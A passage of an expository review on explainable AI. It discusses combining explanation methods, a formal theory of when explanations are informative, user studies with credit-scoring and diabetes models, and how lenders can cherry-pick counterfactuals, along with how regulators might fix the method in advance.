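A bank choosing a new model could reasonably give up a little accuracy for one on which different explainers agree. Its staff would have less room to pick a convenient explanation. But the technique can't show which explanation of the old model was right, so it doesn't help someone the old model has already refused. Agreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. If risk does rise again after the third credit card, a more linear model may miss this, and the explainers could all agree about a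 model that is wrong.

### Pairs in which each explanation corrects the other

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing people two explanations, with the second chosen to prevent likely misreadings of the first. Its main example is a model that predicts heart attacks. An attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's risk, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual prevents this mistake by showing that the prediction would change with lower blood pressure and more exercise. On its own, the counterfactual could make the patient think that blood pressure and exercise mattered most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol did.

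To design a pair, one first writes down what an explanation states and what people tend to read into it. The second explanation then has to meet four criteria:

- **Novelty.** It adds information that the first one lacks.
- **Granularity.** It can offer a broader or a more detailed view, such as the whole model instead of one case.
- **Non-redundancy.** It repeats little of the first.
- **Coherency.** It shares enough with the first for people to connect them.

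The last two pull against each other. Xuan and colleagues think that decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, and that a counterfactual has too little in common with a ranking of features for the model as a whole. They express the balance with three measures. H(X) is the amount of understandable information in explanation X, I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share, and the gain from adding Y is

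$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X; Y).$$

If Y contains five units of information and shares two with X, the gain is three. A designer should look for a large gain and a small but nonzero overlap.

Nobody can yet calculate these quantities. Their names come from information theory, where they have exact definitions based on probabilities. In the paper, H depends on things like the number of features and the format and length of an explanation, but there is no formula or unit, so two designers could assign different values to the same pair. Designers can use the measures as a checklist, but not to show that one pair is better than another.

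Judging overlap by type of explanation is also too coarse, because whether a rule and a counterfactual complement each other depends on which ones the designer picks. The approved loan applicant's anchor, "if the applicant has a regular income and savings, approve", can make savings look required. The counterfactual "without both savings and a repaid loan, the bank would have refused" corrects this, because it implies that losing the savings alone would not have led to a refusal. The other counterfactual, about losing the regular income, leaves the misreading in place.

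### Systems that choose a method from the user's question

If different questions need different methods, software could work out what someone is asking and run the method that suits the question. TalkToModel (Slack and colleagues, 2023) lets people type questions about a model and translates them into operations such as running an explainer. In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) credit TalkToModel as their closest forerunner but think its rule-based generation of example questions limits what people can ask.

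MetaExplainer works in three stages. First, a language model turns the question into a structured record of the type of explanation needed, the features involved and the action to take. For example, the question of why a 60-year-old woman with a BMI of 28 has a raised chance of diabetes becomes a request for a contrastive explanation with conditions on age and BMI. Second, the software looks up the type in a database of explanation types and runs a matching explainer, such as SHAP for contrastive questions, DiCE for counterfactual ones, or a program that extracts rules for requests for a rationale. Third, a language model writes up the results.

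Each stage can introduce errors. Chari and colleagues ran their experiments between April and June 2024, on a dataset of 768 women from the Pima tribe, with these results:

| Stage | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | accuracy of the logical translation (F1) | 59% |
| Running the explainer | faithfulness of SHAP's attributions | 0.71 |
| Running the explainer | fidelity of the extracted rules | 0.31 |
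| Writing the answer | relevance to the question | 66% |
| Writing the answer | faithfulness to the explainer's output | 25% |

The paper's summary mentions 70% faithfulness, which is SHAP's figure. The text that the user reads scored only 25%.

One published example shows how the errors accumulate. The question is about a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18, but the dataset contains only women. MetaExplainer finds no matching cases, so it describes average patients instead. It then presents two rules as the model's rationale for predicting diabetes. One rule predicts no diabetes for a BMI of 32.25 or less, which contradicts the prediction it is supposed to explain.

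These figures are for GPT-3.5 and Llama models from 2024. Current language models would surely read the questions better, but that wouldn't solve the matching problem. Saying that the 60-year-old woman is more likely to have diabetes implies a comparison with someone else, and the structured record has no field for who that is. SHAP will use whatever baseline the programmer set, so its answer may be based on a different comparison from the one the user had in mind.

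#### Correcting the first explanation before showing a second

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, start from a different problem, which is that people may already have misunderstood an explanation by the time they ask a follow-up question. In interviews with nine people, such misunderstandings often persisted with both a dashboard showing several explanations and a chatbot that simply supplied the right explanation.

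Explanation Navigator therefore keeps the first explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it explains why not.
4. It then shows an explanation that can, and says why this one fits the question.

Suppose the screen plots how one applicant's score would change as each feature varies while the others stay fixed. The user asks which feature mattered most, perhaps because one curve is steeper than the rest. The system replies that the curves show the effect of changing a feature, not how much its current value contributed to the score. It then displays SHAP values next to the curves.

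A language model interprets the question and words the reply, while ordinary code calculates the explanations. This prevents the language model from inventing the numbers. For the reply, the designers wrote an entry on each method covering its purpose, how it works and what people can't infer from it.

The quality of those entries limits the system. Sending every question about importance to SHAP treats SHAP as the agreed measure, but researchers have shown that it can rank an irrelevant feature first. A careful entry would state the baseline and warn about such cases. The design also depends on people asking questions. Someone who has misread a chart and is satisfied with it has no reason to ask, so they never see the correction. Showing a complementary pair from the start would reach that person but give everyone else more to read.

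### Which combinations keep the separate answers visible

| Combination | What the user receives | What happens to the separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from counterfactuals | one number per feature | hidden: the routes, directions and amounts disappear |
| CF-SHAP | a number and an arrow per feature | mostly hidden: the user sees only how they differ from the neighbours on average |
| LIME-C and SHAP-C | one set of features | the ranking is hidden, but the user can check the set |
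| Averages and AGREE | one number per feature | hidden, along with any disagreement |
| Merged counterfactuals | one changed case | the other routes disappear |
| Consensus training | any explainer's usual output | visible, but for a different model |
| Complementary pairs | two explanations | visible |
| MetaExplainer | a written answer | visible one question at a time, in a language model's words |
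| Explanation Navigator | both explanations and the reason for the second | visible, with the limits of the first |

Leaving out the original explanations does little harm when the combined result can be tested directly. If SHAP-C finds that removing six films would change a prediction, anyone with access to the model can remove them and check, even if the SHAP ranking used in the search was poor. An average of LIME and SHAP scores can't be tested this way, because it doesn't correspond to any fact about the model. Anyone who publishes an averaged score should therefore publish the original scores beside it.

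## Whether several explanations inform better than one

Two explanations together contain at least as much information as either one alone, but the second may add nothing, and people may misinterpret them when they see both. Part of the problem is mathematical, since some explanations reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other cases.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by which models it rules out. We can draw each model a bank might be using as a map, with income along the bottom and debt up the side, green where the model approves and red where it refuses. An applicant is the same point on every map. When the bank refuses her, we discard every map that is green at that point. When the bank explains the refusal, we also discard every map for which the explanation would be false.

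Now mark a few other applicants on the map at random and look at their colours on the remaining sheets. If some combination of colours has disappeared because of the explanation, the explanation is informative. If every earlier combination is still possible, we have learned nothing definite about how the bank treats those people. In symbols, an explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other cases,

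$$\Pr_{S}\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

F_predict is the stack that remains after the prediction, and F_explain is the smaller stack that remains after the explanation. The subscript S means that we compare the models only on the sample.

An explanation can rule out some models without being informative. A decision tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero for an applicant rules out only trees with a split exactly at that applicant's values. For each of those trees, another tree with the split moved very slightly treats everyone in the sample identically.

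How much an explanation tells someone also depends on which models they considered possible beforehand. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, and an applicant who earns £45,000 learns that her score is 0.45 and that the slope at her income is 0.01 per £1,000. If she knows that the score is a straight line, she can work out that £60,000 would score 0.60. If it could be any smooth curve, it might bend just after £45,000 and reach any value by £60,000. Even if she knows that the curve is nearly straight, the slope doesn't help her, because a tiny wiggle in the curve could give it any slope at that point.

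Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | the slope has a known limit and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor that allows exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
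| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is a tree, even a very deep one |
| Counterfactual from a heuristic search | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| True nearest counterfactual | – | the model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because Shapley values depend on the whole population. Apart from the model's average output, though, they depend only on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains no such inputs, so a deep tree can assign any outputs to the sample and still give the applicant the same Shapley values. This doesn't hold for the loan table, which has three yes-or-no features, so people often share values. There, for example, the Shapley values rule out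 a bank that looks only at savings.

The results for counterfactuals depend on whether the search found the nearest one. Suppose a bank that looks only at income refuses someone who earns £30,000 and reports that £45,000 would be enough. If £45,000 is the nearest income that would be enough, the bank refuses everyone who earns between £15,000 and £45,000. If the search may have missed a nearer one, £40,000 might also be enough, and £46,000 might not. Cheon and colleagues' experiments on credit data showed that real models can be this erratic.

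A bank can make a heuristic counterfactual informative by adding two facts about the model. Suppose it guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.01 per £1,000 of income, and reports that an income of £45,000 scores 0.05 above the threshold. Every income within £5,000 of that then scores above the threshold. The applicant can use these facts, neither of which is itself a counterfactual, to judge how far to trust the counterfactual she was given.

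#### Where the definition is too strict

The definition counts only what someone can conclude with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision therefore counts as uninformative, because a deep tree could refuse any ten people who satisfy the rule and still approve 95% of everyone who does. Yet a random person who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of approval, which most people would call information. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research.

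Advice to one person can also fail the test. "With debts of £5,000 or less and nothing else changed, you would qualify" covers many levels of debt, but only for someone who matches the applicant in every other way. A random sample almost never includes such a person, so counterfactuals found by changing one feature at a time also count as uninformative for complex models.

Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for any good explanation. The debt advice suggests that it isn't always necessary, because the applicant is asking about herself, not a random stranger. Their concern is still partly justified, because her income or age may change slightly before she returns, and the advice may then no longer hold.

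### More explanations of the same model

Günther and colleagues prove that wherever the table's middle column lists one explanation as uninformative, any finite number of explanations from the same method is uninformative too. Seeing SHAP explanations for a thousand applicants therefore doesn't guarantee an understanding of the whole model. Each explanation can hold because of the model's behaviour on a tiny part of the map, so the model could behave in any way at the other points in the sample.

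This result may not hold when anchors overlap. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants with incomes between £30,000 and £50,000, and 80% of those between £30,000 and £40,000. Half of the applicants in the wider range are also in the narrower one. Refusals in the narrower range are 20% of that half, or 10% of the wider group, which is every refusal in the wider group. The two anchors together therefore give a new one with essentially no exceptions, which is that the bank approves applicants with incomes between £40,000 and £50,000.

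The theorem doesn't cover mixtures of different methods. It concerns one method applied to several cases, and its proof deals with each method separately.

The same argument works for some mixtures. Suppose a bank provides a gradient and a heuristic counterfactual, and its score could be any smooth function. We can always construct a score that has the right slope at the applicant, gives the right decision at the counterfactual, and takes any values we like on a finite sample of other people, so the pair rules out no scores for that sample. A mixture that includes a true nearest counterfactual is informative, but only because that counterfactual would be informative alone. Whether other mixtures are informative, such as SHAP with an imperfect anchor, remains an open question. The overlapping anchors show that explanations can sometimes be informative together even when each is uninformative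 alone.

This theory suggests that a bank that wants its customers to understand its decisions would do better to use a simple model than to add more explanations to its letters. Telling applicants that the model is a tree with at most three levels would make each explanation more informative, while a second explanation might not help if they don't know what kind of model it is.

### What people learn from several explanations

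The theory assumes a reader who draws every valid conclusion and no invalid ones. Real readers miss some valid conclusions and draw some invalid ones, and even a single explanation does not always help them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier user studies and finds that some kinds of explanation help people predict a model's output, while others have no benefit or are associated with worse predictions.

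In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal compared LIME, anchors, two other methods and a composite of all four, using models that classified text and tables. People tried to predict the model's output before and after seeing explanations. LIME clearly helped with tables, and a method that showed similar past cases helped people predict the effect of changing an input. The composite included both of these methods but had no comparably clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help. The models were small ones from 2020, but reading four explanations at once is probably about as hard now as it was then.

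#### Several counterfactuals instead of one

Results are better when the explanations are all of the same kind. Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, ran a laboratory study in Paris with 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. They read about Swann, a freelance designer whose loan application ran into trouble because a model rated Swann's solvency insufficient. DiCE generated 23 counterfactuals, each with at most two changes. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw several, and a third saw several with tools for sorting them and judging their feasibility.

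| | One counterfactual | Several | Several, with comparison tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | – | 9.78 | 9.66 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

People who saw several counterfactuals answered about one more of the seven questions correctly. This gain is more impressive because everyone could answer all seven from a counterfactual that appeared in every version. The additional ones may have helped people grasp what a counterfactual is. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), also about loans, found that people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, which suggests that they need this help.

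People were reliably more satisfied than with a single counterfactual only when they had the comparison tools, which did not improve their understanding. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have wrongly credited those tools.

A bank can also give many counterfactuals in one sentence by using a range. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested ranges and single values against no explanation. Ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model, while single values had no statistically significant effect. This supports writing "debts of £5,000 or less" instead of "debts of £5,000", though the difference in significance doesn't by itself prove that ranges are better.

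#### When a second explanation confirms a mistake

Xuan and colleagues found that combining explanation methods can worsen misreadings, even though the case for combining them is that each should correct misreadings of the others. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed each person three explanations of one applicant's credit score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied.

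Nine people first saw the explanations one at a time and drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine judged importance from the shape of the curves.

They then saw the three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the right answer to every question. Many still chose a favourite and used it for everything. One person had ranked the features by their curves, noticed that the SHAP values seemed to agree, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP values and ignored them. Nine interviews are too few to tell how common this is, but they show that a second explanation can create false confidence when it happens to agree with a bad inference from the first.

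#### A trial with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues then tested their remedy, Explanation Navigator, in an online trial. Every participant saw either SHAP values or curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question, and why. The third group's chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer the question.

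Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot and with only the kind of explanation they had started with. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also adds a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
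| SHAP, the six unanswerable ones | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, the six unanswerable ones | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements, but someone who always answered "cannot tell" would score 60%, so some of the gain could come from greater caution. Caution can't explain all of it, because accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions also rose, from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the full system. Extra time may also have helped, since people with a chatbot took about six minutes longer than those without one. But the two chatbot groups took almost equally long, so time doesn't explain the difference between them.

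People thus learned something about the first explanation from the second, even though the second was absent from the test. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast made the first explanation's limits clearer. No group in the trial received a second explanation without a statement of the first one's limits, so the trial can't show whether the second would have helped without that statement, though the interviews suggest that often it wouldn't.

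Ratings were again a poor guide to understanding. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. Among people who saw SHAP values, those who learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than the control group did, although they understood it better. A bank that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might avoid mentioning their limits.

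None of these studies measured overload directly. Overload could explain the composite's poor result in 2020, but so could other causes. In their 2025 proposal for complementary pairs, Xuan and colleagues warned that overly complex pairs could harm trust and increase mental effort, but they left user testing for later. There is clearer evidence that people want more than one explanation. In the online trial, a language model classified about 78% of the questions people asked the chatbots as going beyond the explanation on the screen.

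### When the provider chooses what to show

In these experiments, the researchers wanted participants to understand the model, but a bank that has refused a loan may not want the applicant to understand its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a customer challenging a refusal. In an adversarial situation, the provider benefits from an explanation that makes the decision hard to contest, and it can choose one from many valid explanations without lying.

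Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob has refused. Bob explains that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to 10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have reported the one about gender.

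Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by such a standard. A provider specifies its models, its explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the one that the rule ranks first. The difficulty is that a provider can choose the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has five routes to approval:

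| Route | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the bank has to report route 1, which reveals the role of gender. If the rule is to minimise scaled distance, it reports route 3, which doesn't. Both rules are standard, so an auditor who hears only about the second rule has no obvious reason to object.

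#### How much an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a provider hiding explanations, using the Adult income data, a random forest and a version of DiCE that searches at random. Their hypothetical provider hid every counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When it falsely claimed to choose by distance, an auditor with its code could see that some of the reported explanations weren't the nearest available. When it claimed to choose by the number of changes, none of the first ten cases revealed the deception, but eight of the first hundred did.

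An auditor without the random settings has a harder task, because random variation can conceal deliberate selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each on the same 500 cases. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the search could change the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the search that hid those features produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so it looked better by that measure.

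#### Whether another explanation can expose the first

Requiring the bank to show a certain number of explanations isn't enough to stop it from concealing the role of gender. In the table, two routes leave gender unchanged and three change it. A bank that had to show two routes could pick the two that leave gender unchanged. If it had to show three of these five, at least one would change gender, but the bank could run its search for longer and find more routes that don't.

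Explanations are a better check on a model when its owner doesn't choose them. If a consumer group could run its own counterfactual search on Bob's model, it would probably find that changing Alice's gender was enough to change the decision. Combining methods with different weaknesses can also expose problems that one method misses. The models that researchers built to fool LIME and SHAP appear fair only on artificial inputs, so a search of real customers' records could still reveal discrimination.

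Bordt and colleagues are sceptical of such checks. They argue that an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that it is usually better to test the decisions directly. With access to Bob's model, the consumer group could change Alice's gender and run the model again. This objection is strong only when people already know what to test.

Customers without access to the model can still compare their explanations. Suppose a bank says its model adds up weighted features and applies a threshold. It tells a woman who earns £40,000 that she would have qualified with £60,000, and a man who earns £60,000 that he would have qualified with £40,000, with nothing else changed. In a weighted sum, a higher income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the bank's description of its model must be false.

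The comparison works only because the bank has committed to a simple kind of model. Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking from the explanations alone if the model, the method and the ranking rule could be anything. Knowing that a model is simple therefore makes explanations more informative and false ones easier to expose.

### Fixing the method in advance

Because detection is difficult, Hinns and colleagues want to limit the provider's choices before it sees any results. The provider would disclose its full procedure, including the random seeds and the amount of computation. If the method involves chance, a policy would set the seeds or require the provider to combine results from several seeds. Regulators would agree on standards for each field, such as banking, that specify the kinds of model, the search method, the ranking rule and the changes that count as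 feasible.

If a bank only discloses its explanation procedure, an auditor who reproduces an explanation can confirm that the procedure could have produced it, but not how many other procedures the bank tried first. A standard set by a regulator mostly solves this problem, because the bank no longer chooses the procedure. The bank would still choose its model, though, and Günther and colleagues cite research on developing models together with explanations that always look harmless.

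A standard for refused applicants would also have to deal with features they can't change, such as gender. A bank might leave gender out of the search to give useful advice or to hide discrimination, and an outsider couldn't tell which. The standard could therefore require two counterfactuals, one from a search over all features and one from a search over only those the applicant can change. If both searches ranked routes by the number of changes, the woman with five routes would see route 1 from the first and a route she could take from the second.

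Ranking by scaled distance would keep gender hidden, because both searches would return route 3. If a standard fixes the method, whoever writes the standard makes this choice instead of the bank. They could guard against a bad choice by also requiring the bank to rescore each refused applicant with only the gender changed.
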